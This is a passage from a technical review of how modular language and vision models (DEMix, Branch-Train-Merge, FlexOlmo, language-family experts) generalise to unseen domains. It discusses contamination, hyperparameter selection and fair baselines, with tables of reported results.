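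Poorly matched images are also harder to classify, often because the object is small or the scene cluttered. Even a model trained on the test domain scored 91.0% on the well-matched images and 75.8% on the others. CLIPood scored 6.3 points below that model on the first group and 18.7 points below it on the second. These gaps are a fairer indication of how much CLIPood relied on pretraining than its raw scores. The size of the contrast also depends on the cut-off between the groups, which Teterwak and colleagues placed where accuracy began to rise. Still, the split takes almost no extra work, and anyone comparing modules with a monolithic model could report results for both groups. An advantage that appears only on the well-matched images probably comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining.

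### Whether web-trained language models leave anything unseen

It is often impossible to check what was in a language model's pretraining data. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 32 languages from five families. They then tested it on 22 related languages left out of this training, including Polish, Swedish and Urdu. They note that these languages may well have been in Gemma's original pretraining data, whose language mix its developers have not published.

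The scores suggest that the model already knew many of the held-out languages. Before any further training, it answered 65.2% of reading questions correctly in those languages, compared with 69.9% in the languages chosen for training. None of the further-trained versions beat the original model on the held-out languages. For reading, then, the experiment mostly measures how much Polish or Urdu each design forgets, rather than how well it copes with an unfamiliar language.

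One alternative is to test on text written after the model's training data ends. This has become harder as developers update their models more often. *Beyond Passing Tests*, an October 2026 review of AI-generated code, found that the training data of some leading models runs to mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of new material. Several developers don't state an end date. The review also indicates how much older tests can leak into training data. Given only the text of a bug report, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, but at most 53% of the time on other projects. Also, new text may not come from a new domain. A bug report from last month contains new facts but reads much like earlier ones.

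The opposite approach is to train only on old text, so that everything modern is unseen. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and compute trained on web text. Python is very unlike anything in the old text. When the prompt included example programs, models trained on the old text solved a few Python problems, though far fewer than the modern models. Every correct answer from the old-text models was a single simple line or a small edit to one of the examples.

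Even here, the separation was imperfect, and the 1930 model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany because a filter had missed some documents with wrong dates or later footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar project that tested models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. As expected, models trained on historical text assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after their cut-off dates, but this alone does not rule out leakage.

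Researchers can also try to detect whether a model trained on a particular dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) puts examples from a dataset in the prompt and measures how the model's confidence on other items changes. Confidence usually rises for an unseen dataset, because the examples are informative, but can fall for one the model has memorised, because they disrupt its recall. The method clearly separated seen from unseen datasets in the paper's experiments. However, *Critical Confabulation* (2025) relies mainly on models with published training data, such as OLMo, on the grounds that no reliable detection method works across all models. Researchers can search published training data for the test domain directly, which makes these models the best choice for comparing designs.

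It is unclear whether any common kind of text is new to a large web-trained model. If a modular model and a monolithic one have both already learned the test domain, their scores are little evidence of which would generalise better to a new one. Private archives and hospital records are more promising sources of unseen text, but they are hard to turn into public benchmarks. For many users, this problem doesn't matter. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system trained on everybody in the world, which would be useful even though it would never need to generalise to a new person.

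### Choosing settings

Researchers can also leak information about the test domain when they choose a learning rate, a stopping point or a number of experts. They would normally keep the settings that do best on a validation set, but when the test domain is meant to be unseen, they cannot legitimately use validation data from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing among the 20 random combinations of settings in DomainBed. The last column below leaves out Colored MNIST, the dataset in which the link between colour and label reverses.

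| Rule | Which settings it picks | ERM mean, seven datasets | ERM mean without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Best on data kept back from the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Best on average when each training domain is held out in turn, followed by retraining on all of them | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation | Best on data kept back from the test domain | 68.9% | 70.7% |

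Leave-one-domain-out validation gave the lowest mean accuracy, although it seems closest to the real goal. Most of the drop comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. That dataset has only three domains, so after setting aside one for testing and another for validation, the network trains on just one. On the other six datasets, the drop is less than a point.

Test-domain validation selects models using data from the domain that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 looks at the test domain and included it for reference only. It raised ERM's mean accuracy by 1.9 points, slightly more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst of the nine training methods under training-domain validation. Comparing methods that used different validation rules can therefore make one look better when it isn't. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for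 features that support the same classifier in every domain, scored 66.0% under training-domain validation and 69.2% under test-domain validation. Comparing the second figure with ERM's 67.0% under training-domain validation suggests a gain of 2.2 points. When both methods follow the same rule, invariant risk minimisation is 1.0 point behind ERM under training-domain validation and 0.3 points ahead under test-domain validation.

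Training-domain validation can favour networks that exploit misleading patterns, because a pattern that holds in all the training domains also holds in the validation data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, showed that networks with high validation accuracy during training often did badly on the test domain for this reason. They paired each validation image with one that had similar domain-specific features, such as colour, but a different label, so that colour no longer helped predict the label. Using the same pairing in training as well, they reached 71.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST without looking at the test domain. The best possible accuracy is 75%, because the dataset's creators flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

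Testing each model on several domains also reduces the gain from peeking. Yu and colleagues trained networks on half of a dataset's domains, tested them on the other half, and measured how much accuracy rose when they chose settings by test scores. Choosing settings separately for DomainNet's quick drawings, real photographs and sketches raised mean accuracy by 0.82 points, while making one choice for all three raised it by 0.53. On NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by surroundings such as autumn or water, the gain fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points for one half of the domains and from 0.49 to 0.10 for the other. Settings that must suit three domains can't be fitted as closely to any one of them, so language-model tests with eight or sixteen held-out sources should be less vulnerable than tests with one, although peeking would still help a little.

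A method can be good even if its developers used the test domains to design it. Mucsányi and colleagues criticise the original paper on RSC, which trains a network while hiding the features it relies on most. Its developers compared ways of choosing which features to hide by their accuracy on the PACS test domains, where the mean rose from 79.9% for the baseline to 82.9% for the best variant. Some of that gain may come from the selection. But RSC also came second in Yu and colleagues' re-ranking with MoCo-v2 weights, 2.2 points ahead of ERM, so the idea may have been sound.

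### Unequal resources

A fair baseline should have the same resources as the modular system, but no single baseline matches all of them. Suppose a modular system has eight experts with 1 billion parameters each. Each expert trains on 10 billion words from its own domain, and a router runs one expert per input. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words, so training the eight experts takes about as much compute as training one model with 1 billion parameters on all 80 billion words.

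| What is equal | Monolithic baseline | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion parameters | Monolithic, which costs eight times as much to run and, on the same words, to train |
| Training compute | 1 billion parameters, 80 billion words | Modular, which has eight times the parameters to store knowledge in |
| Inference cost | 1 billion parameters if one expert runs, 8 billion if all do | Modular if one expert runs, monolithic if all do |
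| Data | Any size, the same 80 billion words | Whichever side has more parameters or compute |

Matching total parameters makes sense if memory is the main constraint, since a server may have to hold all eight experts. Matching training compute suits a developer with a fixed training budget, and matching inference compute suits one who pays for every query. Mixture-of-experts models such as EMO complicate the inference comparison because they use little compute per token but still need substantial memory to load.

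Matching models by inference compute is especially tricky on unseen domains, because the router may run more experts there. For example, a modular system with eight experts may run only one on a familiar legal document, so a monolithic baseline the size of one expert is a fair match. On a poem that suits none of the experts, the router may mix all eight, and the system then uses eight times as much compute as the baseline. Comparisons on unseen domains should therefore report how many experts ran on those domains, not just the average over familiar ones.

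Mixing several experts can also help because averaging models is effective on unseen domains, even when none of them specialises. In Teterwak and colleagues' experiments, averaging a single network's weights over the course of training raised ERM's accuracy on the poorly matched images from 47.0% to 53.0%. A useful control is to train the same number of experts on random splits of the data, which keeps the system's size but removes the specialisation.

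Systems trained on the same data can still differ in other ways that affect the comparison. Ahuja and Blevins trained five experts, one per language family, on 5 billion tokens each, and a monolithic model on the combined 25 billion. All six models have 4 billion parameters, so running one expert takes as much compute as running the monolithic model, though the experts take five times the storage. On the training languages, the experts averaged 69.6% in reading comprehension, almost the same as the original model they started from, while the monolithic model dropped to 60.2%. This gap may not be due to specialisation, because each expert also trained on a fifth as much new text and so had less opportunity to forget. The runs also had different training schedules and stopping rules. In translation, the monolithic model did much better, scoring 53.7 against the experts' 44.1 on a scale of up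 to 100.

Datasets of equal size can also differ in quality. When Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If one expert's domain consists of old scanned books, its weak results may be due to poor transcription rather than the modular design.

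Unequal effort can also distort the comparison. The plain ERM baseline in DomainBed beat the best earlier published result on PACS, by 85.7% to 84.5%, and on Office-Home, by 67.5% to 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. The earlier methods might also improve with the same treatment, so the result does not refute them, but a neglected baseline can evidently score a point or two too low. Giving every method the same 20 tuning trials is reasonable, though it somewhat disadvantages modular systems, which have more settings to search, such as the number of experts and the threshold for using them.

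### Unequal knowledge

The last distortion arises when only one model receives extra information about the test input. A modular language model may receive a label identifying a passage as a court opinion, which lets it pick the legal expert directly, while the monolithic model gets only the passage. For a domain seen in training, adding the label to the monolithic model's input gives both models the same information. For an unseen domain, no expert has the right label, so somebody has to decide which known domain is closest, and that decision gives the modular model information about the test domain.

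The comparison can also be distorted if only the modular system uses sample text from the new domain. DEMIX can estimate its expert weights from 100 sample passages and reuse them for the rest of the domain (a cached prior). A monolithic model could use the same passages, for example by training on them briefly or including some in its prompt. If it doesn't, part of the modular system's lead may come from the sample rather than from its modular design.

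Giving only one system extra information can distort the comparison. In Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiment, the modular system led the single network on new speakers by 8.2 points when neither had information about the speaker, and by 9.9 points when both did. The lead would have been 17.1 points if only the modular system had had this information.

Mucsányi and colleagues advise listing everything a method uses and comparing it only with methods that use the same things, whatever the setting is called. Some methods advertised as working without domain labels use an equivalent under another name. Looking at the test data can also leak information, even if the developer sees no scores. A developer who reads a few of the held-out contracts and then adds a legal adapter to the collection has used knowledge of the test domain, even though the adapter wasn't trained on any contracts from that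 domain.

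## Weighting domain experts on text from a new source

Some of the most direct tests of modules on unseen domains come from language models that have one expert for each source of text. In 2021, Gururangan and colleagues tested one such model, DEMix, against monolithic models trained on the same eight sources. In 2022, much the same group introduced Branch-Train-Merge, which separates the experts completely. When text comes from a new source, neither system has a matching expert, so both have to work out from the text itself how much weight to give each expert.

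### One feedforward expert per domain

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. DEMix shares its attention layers across domains but replaces each feedforward layer with eight parallel ones, called experts, one for each training domain. During training, the expert that matches a document's source label gets a weight of 1 for every token, and the other seven get 0. DEMix has no router to train, so it can't end up using only a few of its experts, as systems with learned routing sometimes do.

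The largest DEMix model has 7.0 billion parameters, but in training each document passes through only about 1.3 billion of them. Gururangan and colleagues compared it with a monolithic model of 1.3 billion parameters, which takes the same computation to train. They also tried alternating shared and expert feedforward layers, but in early experiments this hurt performance on the training domains, especially those whose vocabulary overlapped least with the others.

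Each expert specialised, predicting its own domain better than any other expert did. The newswire and medical experts did badly on most other domains, while the web and news experts transferred much better, probably because their training text was more varied.

### Estimating which experts suit a text

At test time, DEMix can replace the hard assignment with a weighted average of the eight experts' predictions:

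p(next word | text) = w₁p₁(next word | text) + … + w₈p₈(next word | text).

Here pⱼ is the model's prediction when it uses expert j. The weights are the domain posterior, which is the estimated probability, given the text so far, that it belongs to each training domain. Bayes' rule gives

wⱼ = πⱼpⱼ(text) / (π₁p₁(text) + … + π₈p₈(text)),

where pⱼ(text) is the probability that expert j assigned to the words so far, and πⱼ is the prior, the weight that domain j has before the system processes any of them. The method needs no extra parameters and no separate classifier, because an expert that predicts the text well automatically gets more weight. The cost is that all eight experts have to process the text.

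Gururangan and colleagues compared three priors. The uniform prior gives each of the eight domains equal probability. The updating prior is a moving average of the posteriors from earlier passages in the same test set. Each passage counts 0.3 times as much as the one after it, so the most recent passage supplies about 70% of the prior and the one before it 21%. The cached prior is a fixed estimate from the 100 sample passages mentioned earlier, each 1,024 tokens long.

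Suppose a system has medical, news and legal experts, and the new source is a hospital's newsletter. The table shows invented weights for the three experts after the first few words of an article.

| | Medical | News | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words so far (billionths) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight with a uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cached prior from earlier newsletters | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
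| Weight with the cached prior | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "volunteers" as the next word | 1% | 4% | 0.5% |

The opening words sound medical, so with a uniform prior the medical expert gets the most weight and the system gives "volunteers" a probability of 1.9%. With the cached prior, the news expert gets the most weight, since earlier newsletters read more like local news, and the probability rises to 2.7%. Using the medical expert alone would have given a probability of 1%.

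### DEMix on eight unseen sources

The table shows mean perplexity on the eight held-out sources at four model sizes. Each size is the number of parameters on one graphics processor, which holds the shared layers and one expert. The "balanced" monolithic model is the fairer baseline because, like the experts, it trained on equal amounts of data from each domain.

| System | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B |
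|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 25.9 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Monolithic, balanced | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each source | 28.8 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Plain average of the experts | 27.2 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Weighted, uniform prior | 24.5 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Weighted, updating prior | 21.9 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| Weighted, cached prior | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

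Single experts did much worse than the monolithic models, even though Gururangan and colleagues chose the best expert for each source by its test score, which a real system could not do. Each new source evidently resembles several old ones in part, and no single expert covers enough of it.

Weighting the experts helps, but whether DEMix beats the monolithic model depends largely on the prior. With a uniform prior, DEMix does worse than the balanced monolithic model at every size except the smallest. It matches or beats that model only when it can use other passages from the same source. The cached prior uses 102,400 tokens of such text, about the length of a novel. Gururangan and colleagues found that the estimates usually settled after about half that amount, but a developer with a single unfamiliar document has no such sample.

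The updating prior does nearly as well without a sample, because it learns from the test passages as they arrive. But this relies on successive passages coming from the same source, as they do in a test set of contracts or tweets. If a chatbot got a legal question, then a poem, then a bug report, each passage would help little in weighting the experts for the next.

The prior's effect is puzzlingly large. Multiplying the formula's predictions for successive words gives the probability of the whole passage, which equals the average of the eight experts' probabilities for it, weighted by the prior. With a uniform prior, this is at least one-eighth of the best expert's probability. Over 1,024 tokens, a factor of eight changes perplexity by only 0.2%, since 8 to the power 1/1,024 is about 1.002. So if the system had followed the formula exactly, no other prior could have lowered perplexity by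 more than 0.2%. But at the largest size, the cached prior lowered it by 9%, from 18.7 to 17.0. The weights in the experiments must have depended on the prior, and therefore on the sample from the new source, much more than the formula implies.

DEMix's lead over the balanced monolithic model shrinks as the models grow. With the cached prior, its perplexity is 15% lower at 125 million parameters, 7% at 350 million, 5% at 760 million and less than 1% at 1.3 billion. The monolithic model also caught up on the training domains as size increased, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that larger monolithic models become better at fitting all the domains at once. If so, a much larger DEMix might have no advantage on new sources. However, the lead did not decline steadily when Li and colleagues trained both designs again for Branch-Train-Merge. On the same sources, it was 7%, 4%, 8% and 4% from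 the smallest size to the largest. The original trend may therefore partly reflect the training budget or chance.

DEMix gained most on tweets, where it did 67% better than the monolithic models on average across the four sizes. On the other sources, it did better than them or about as well. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the gain on tweets to the model drawing on several experts. But a big gain on one source can dominate a mean over eight. At 1.3 billion parameters, DEMix's mean perplexity is only 0.1 better than the balanced model's, or 0.8 points summed over all eight sources. A 67% improvement on tweets would change that sum by far more, so either the gain on tweets was much smaller at this size or DEMix did slightly worse on some of the other sources.

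The estimated weights were often sensible. Computational linguistics papers went mostly to the computer science expert, and Yelp reviews to a mix of the product review, web and Reddit experts. COVID-19 papers drew on the news and newswire experts as well as the medical expert. More surprisingly, commercial contracts and GitHub code both went mainly to the web expert. Contracts share their subject with court opinions but are written differently, and the web includes many contracts. An expert trained on varied text can therefore be more useful for a new source than the specialist whose label seems to fit. Even text from a training domain was split among experts, with Reddit comments giving about 80% of the weight to the Reddit expert, 11% to web and 8% to news. Weighting the experts also lowered perplexity on the training domains, from 13.8 to 13.4 at the largest model size.

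If a developer has more text from the new source, training an expert on it helps much more than reweighting the old ones. Gururangan and colleagues copied the most probable expert for each of the eight new sources and trained the copy for an hour on eight graphics processors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. At the largest size, mean perplexity on those sources fell from 17.0 to 12.5. The sources are no longer unseen after this training, so the result measures adaptation to a domain. A monolithic model trained further on the new text did about as well as the modular one on old books but worse on COVID-19 and computational linguistics papers. It also got worse on some of its original domains.

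Switching off a domain's expert simulates an unseen domain with less compute than training a new model without that domain. In the smallest model, switching off each domain's expert in turn raised mean perplexity on the missing domain from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 reached in the retraining test described earlier. The model still retains some information about the missing domain because its shared attention layers were trained on it.

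### Branch-Train-Merge

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li and colleagues separated the attention layers too, so each expert is a complete language model. They first trained one model on all eight domains in a seed phase, then copied it eight times and trained each copy on a single domain, with no communication between the copies. In the main experiments, the seed phase took half of the training budget. For text from a new source, the system estimates a cached prior from 100 passages, as DEMix does, and uses it to weight the average of the eight experts' predictions.

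The table gives mean perplexity for the largest models. All five systems had the same training budget, measured in updates.

| System | Total parameters | Training domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic, balanced | 1.3B | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 7B | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Separate experts after a seed phase | 10.4B | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Separate experts, no seed phase | 10.4B | 13.3 | 17.8 |
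| Experts on random splits, after a seed phase | 10.4B | 17.4 | 20.4 |

On unseen domains, the experts' perplexity was 11% lower than the monolithic model's, and the gap was between 10% and 14% at every size. Li and colleagues repeated the smallest runs with eight random seeds. The monolithic model averaged 25.2 and the experts 22.4, with standard deviations below 0.2, so the difference is not due to noise.

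Comparisons between the two papers are less reliable. The balanced monolithic model scored 17.1 in the DEMix experiments and 18.4 here, with the same test sources and a similar amount of training. That difference is larger than DEMix's lead in either paper. The experts' score of 16.3 is better than both baselines, but only 5% better than the stronger one.

The comparison also matches training compute, which favours the modular system. Running all eight experts takes about eight times as much computation per token as running the monolithic model, and a monolithic model with 10.4 billion parameters might well do better.

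### Does specialisation matter, or just the number of models?

To check whether the gains came simply from averaging several models, Li and colleagues pooled the training data, divided it into eight random parts and repeated the procedure. These experts had the same number of parameters and the same seed phase as the specialised ones, but each trained on a mix of all the domains. Their perplexity on unseen domains was 20.4, worse than the monolithic model's 18.4.

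The control makes it unlikely that the gains came from extra parameters alone, but it is a somewhat harsh test of ordinary ensembles. Half the training budget goes to the seed phase and the rest is split eight ways, so each expert gets about 56% as much training as the monolithic model. Specialists make up for this by concentrating their remaining training on one domain, which generalists don't do. Li and colleagues suggest that the random experts also made similar mistakes, in which case averaging would cancel few of them. Eight fully trained generalists would probably beat one, but they would take eight times as much training.

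Running eight models is expensive, so Li and colleagues also tried averaging the experts' weights to make a single model:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w₈θ₈,

where θⱼ is the full list of expert j's weights and wⱼ comes from the domain posterior. The merged model costs no more to run than the monolithic one. On the training domains, it had a perplexity of 13.4 at the largest size, between the full set of experts (13.0) and the monolithic model (14.2). On unseen domains, it beat the monolithic model at the three larger sizes but not at the smallest. Equal weights did not work. They gave a perplexity of 19.5 on unseen domains, which is worse than the monolithic model, so the estimate of which experts suit the text is doing useful work here.

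Weight averaging also depends on the seed phase. When the experts trained separately from the start, averaging their weights gave perplexities in the thousands, even though they began with the same random weights. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) confirmed that averaging the weights of models trained from scratch can produce nonsense, and averaged predictions instead.

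They used the experts to forecast how well a monolithic model would do if it trained on a particular mix of seven sources. They combined the experts with fixed weights equal to the proportions in the mix. The resulting ranking of 48 candidate mixes, by average loss on the training sources, had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking. But the forecast losses were further from the true values than a constant guess at the average would have been. In theory, the ideal model for a mix is a weighted combination of ideal single-domain experts, with weights that depend on the text. The poor loss forecasts suggest that fixed weights may not reproduce what a jointly trained model learns.

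### How much training to share

The seed phase sets how much the experts have in common. With no seed phase, they share only their random starting weights. If the seed phase takes the whole training budget, the system is the monolithic model. Varying the length of the seed phase therefore shows how much shared training is best, which differs between familiar and unfamiliar text.

At the largest size, removing the seed phase raised perplexity from 13.0 to 13.3 on the training domains and from 16.3 to 17.8 on unseen domains, a relative increase about four times as large. The experts without a seed phase still beat the monolithic model at that size, but they did worse at 350 million parameters (21.3 against 20.8) and tied with it at 750 million (19.3). Experts split from the start therefore do not reliably beat a monolithic model on new sources.

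Li and colleagues then varied the seed phase's share of a fixed training budget. Perplexity on the training domains was lowest when the seed phase took roughly 20–50% of the updates, while perplexity on unseen domains was lowest when it took 50–80%. This fits the earlier point that separate experts can't learn general features of English from one another. Some specialisation still helped on unseen domains, since the best share for them was well below 100%.

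A longer seed phase also gives each expert more training, because the whole budget goes to one shared model before the split. Each expert gets 30% as much training as the monolithic model when the seed phase is 20% of the budget, and 82.5% when it is 80%. The preference for a long seed phase may therefore come partly from the amount of training, not just its variety.

The difference between the two optima matters little in practice, because perplexity varied little for any seed phase between 20% and 80%, and even 10% gave most of the benefit over having none. A developer who doesn't know whether users will bring familiar or unfamiliar text could use half the budget for the seed phase and lose very little either way. However, most of the unseen sources in this test share a subject or genre with a training source, and the best seed phase could well be longer for more unusual text.

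The data used in the seed phase also matters for performance on new sources. Li and colleagues trained the smallest seed model on different collections and measured perplexity on the unseen domains after the experts had specialised.

| Text used in the seed phase | Perplexity on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| All eight training domains | 22.7 |
| Wikipedia | 23.2 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 23.5 |
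| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 24.6 |
| JavaScript code | 24.9 |
| Monolithic model, for comparison | 25.5 |

They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the seed text, since even JavaScript gave a better result than the monolithic model. But experts with no seed phase scored 23.4 or 24.1 at this size in their other runs, so the two programming collections probably did not help on unseen domains. The benefit seems to come from varied prose.

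A varied seed phase helps with new domains, but it makes a training domain harder to remove later. If developers switch off that domain's expert, what the seed model learned about the domain remains in all the other experts. Switching off the relevant expert raised mean perplexity on the training domains by 9.4 points after a seed phase on all eight domains, compared with 13.6 points after a seed phase on JavaScript.

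### Sixty-four experts

Li and colleagues then scaled the method up to 64 training domains and 16 unseen ones. They added the training domains in four batches, starting each new expert from a weighted average of the existing experts' weights instead of from the original seed model. Each expert had 350 million parameters, for a total of 22.4 billion. On both training and unseen domains, the experts performed about as well as a monolithic model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training them took 2,565 GPU hours, compared with 6,144 for the monolithic model.

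As the number of training domains rose from 8 to 64, a monolithic model with a fixed budget got worse at its original domains, while the experts stayed the same or improved because later training never changes an existing expert. On unseen text, the larger collection of experts only matched the monolithic model, but it needed about 40% of the compute, so the main evidence here is about training efficiency.

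The weights were concentrated on a few experts, and on unseen domains those were usually sensible choices:

| Unseen source | Experts with the most weight |
|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Film and TV reviews (0.66), book reviews (0.11), news (0.05) |
| TeX (typesetting code) | Stack Exchange (0.64), Markdown (0.22), HTML (0.05) |
| Tweets about COVID-19 | Twitter (0.48), 2021 news (0.29), Hacker News (0.05) |
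| Commercial contracts | Web pages (0.30), court opinions (0.21), Supreme Court opinions (0.14) |
| Bills in the US Congress | Supreme Court opinions (0.21), web text (0.13), Stack Exchange (0.11) |

Film reviews and TeX each closely resemble a training domain, and a single expert gets about two-thirds of the weight. For COVID-19 tweets, one expert matched the style and another the topic. Congressional bills have no close match, and even the top three experts together get less than half the weight. The spread of the weights could therefore roughly indicate how unfamiliar a source is, though the weight might also be spread out because the source closely matches several experts.

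Because the weights are so concentrated, running the top eight experts gave almost the same perplexity as running all 64. The eight experts have 2.8 billion parameters in total, so running them still takes about twice as much computation per token as the monolithic model of 1.3 billion. Using only the top expert did worse than using eight, but better than a monolithic model with the same training budget. All these results require a sample of text from the new source to set the weights, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

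### FlexOlmo and tasks with a matching expert

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo, the 2025 system with a frozen public module, so that organisations could contribute experts trained on private data without sharing the data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter public model on 1 trillion tokens and each of seven experts on 50 billion. The router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, whereas DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge weight experts by how well they predict the text. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion of them at a time.

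The tests covered 31 tasks, including multiple-choice exams, programming and poetry. The baseline "BTM" is a version of Branch-Train-Merge that weights the two most suitable models by the probability each assigns to the test question.

| Tasks | Expert with matching data | Public model | BTM | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | Code | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
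| Writing poems | Creative writing | 47.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific literature | Academic papers | 48.1 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Writing news | News | 76.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| MMLU exam questions | None specific | 55.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Nine multiple-choice sets | None specific | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Five question-answering sets | None specific | 58.8 | 57.7 | 59.8 |

FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over all the task groups, compared with 47.6 for BTM and 42.4 for the public model. The largest gains were on tasks that match one of the experts, such as mathematics and programming. On the general tasks in the last three rows, it beat the public model by 1 to 4.5 points.

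Those general tasks are the closest FlexOlmo comes to a test without a matching expert, and the small gains there are encouraging because the experts were often bad at such tasks on their own. In a smaller version with four experts, the code expert alone scored 38.7 on the nine multiple-choice sets, against the public model's 68.4, so sending a whole question to the wrong expert could greatly reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues had a language model choose one expert per question, the average score was about 40, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo's token-by-token routing. FlexOlmo's router often uses the public module, which appears to protect performance on general questions.

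However, general exam questions are not an unseen domain in the sense of the earlier experiments, because the public web text covers many subjects. Shi and colleagues did not hold out whole sources of text and measure perplexity on them. The closest they came was removing the news expert, after which scores fell on news writing and barely changed on other tasks. This shows that a data owner can withdraw, but news writing is an easy test of an unseen domain, since the public model already scored 76.0 without a news expert. Removing the mathematics expert would have been a harder test.

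FlexOlmo's comparison with joint training is more informative about modularity in general. With four experts, it averaged 47.8, against 46.3 for a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with the same amount of computation. A jointly trained model with twice the computation, enough to cover all the data, scored 51.5. Separate training was therefore less accurate than joint training when both systems learned from the same data, but not when both used the same amount of computation.

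Later work suggests that the experts need not be full-sized. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced six of FlexOlmo's experts with adapters that each store a compressed version of the difference between an expert and the public model. Their best combination averaged 47.18 with 10.75 billion parameters, against 45.46 with 33.27 billion for the full-sized experts. They chose the adapter sizes using scores on the same benchmarks, so some of this gain may come from selection. The benchmarks again follow FlexOlmo's and include no held-out domain. If the result holds up, it would mean that most of what an expert needs is already in the shared model, which fits the finding that shared training helps experts on new text.

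### Languages left out of training

The 2026 experiment by Ahuja and Blevins, which used one expert per language family, comes closer to testing specialised experts on unfamiliar text, despite the doubts about what the base model, Gemma, had already learned. For example, the Slavic expert trained on six languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, and its held-out languages included Polish and Czech. Ahuja and Blevins also tested a single model made by averaging all five experts' weights equally.

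The table shows perplexity on the held-out languages, averaged within each family.

| Family | Base model | Monolithic, all families | Family's own expert | Average of the five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavic | 7.36 | 9.16 | 7.64 | 7.10 |
| Germanic | 8.56 | 11.44 | 9.23 | 8.30 |
| Indic | 8.99 | 14.70 | 9.76 | 8.94 |
| Austronesian | 14.04 | 28.36 | 28.35 | 14.17 |
| Romance | 7.90 | 9.07 | 7.93 | 7.57 |

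Each family's expert did worse than the base model on held-out languages from that family, although the difference for Romance is tiny. Learning six Slavic languages made the model slightly worse at predicting Polish and Czech, presumably because it lost more than it transferred. The monolithic model did worse still, and on Austronesian languages the expert and the monolithic model both had roughly double the base model's perplexity. The experts mostly beat the monolithic model, but neither did as well as the base model.

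Averaging the experts reversed this in four of the five families, and in the fifth the averaged model came within 1% of the base model. Reading comprehension followed a similar pattern. On the held-out languages, the base model scored 65.2%, the averaged model 64.7%, the family experts 62.6% and the monolithic model 53.0%.

Part of the explanation may be that averaging five experts cancels many of the changes each one made. On the training languages too, the averaged model's perplexity (9.06) was closer to the base model's (10.19) than to the experts' (7.30). It kept about 40% of the experts' gain on these languages while avoiding nearly all of their losses on the others. Equal weights had failed in Branch-Train-Merge, but those experts had diverged further from a much less developed seed model. Gemma's original pretraining works like a very long seed phase, which makes the experts similar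 enough to average.

Ahuja and Blevins assigned each held-out language to a language-family expert by its label, so their experiment doesn't test DEMix's method of estimating weights from a sample of the new text. They assigned Lithuanian and Latvian, which are Baltic languages, to the Slavic expert. Weights estimated from a sample of Lithuanian might have produced a better mixture, perhaps one that gave some weight to the unmodified base model.

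The ranking changed for translation, where the monolithic model averaged 42.9 out of 100 on the held-out languages and the family experts averaged 38.4. Almost all of the monolithic model's improvement over the base model came from translating into English, where its score rose from 31.8 to 51.3. In the other direction it rose only from 34.4 to 34.6. On Indic and Austronesian languages, the experts translated worse than the base model. The Austronesian expert returned nothing for 58% of translations in the languages it had trained on, so its low scores are weak evidence about specialisation. But the monolithic model's large gain in translation into English shows that a design can do worse on perplexity and reading comprehension in unfamiliar languages and still translate better.

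## When weighted experts come with a guarantee

DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge give the most weight to the experts that assign a text the highest probability. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) proved that if a new domain is a mixture of known ones, a suitable weighting of this kind keeps the error there about as low as each expert's error on its own domain.

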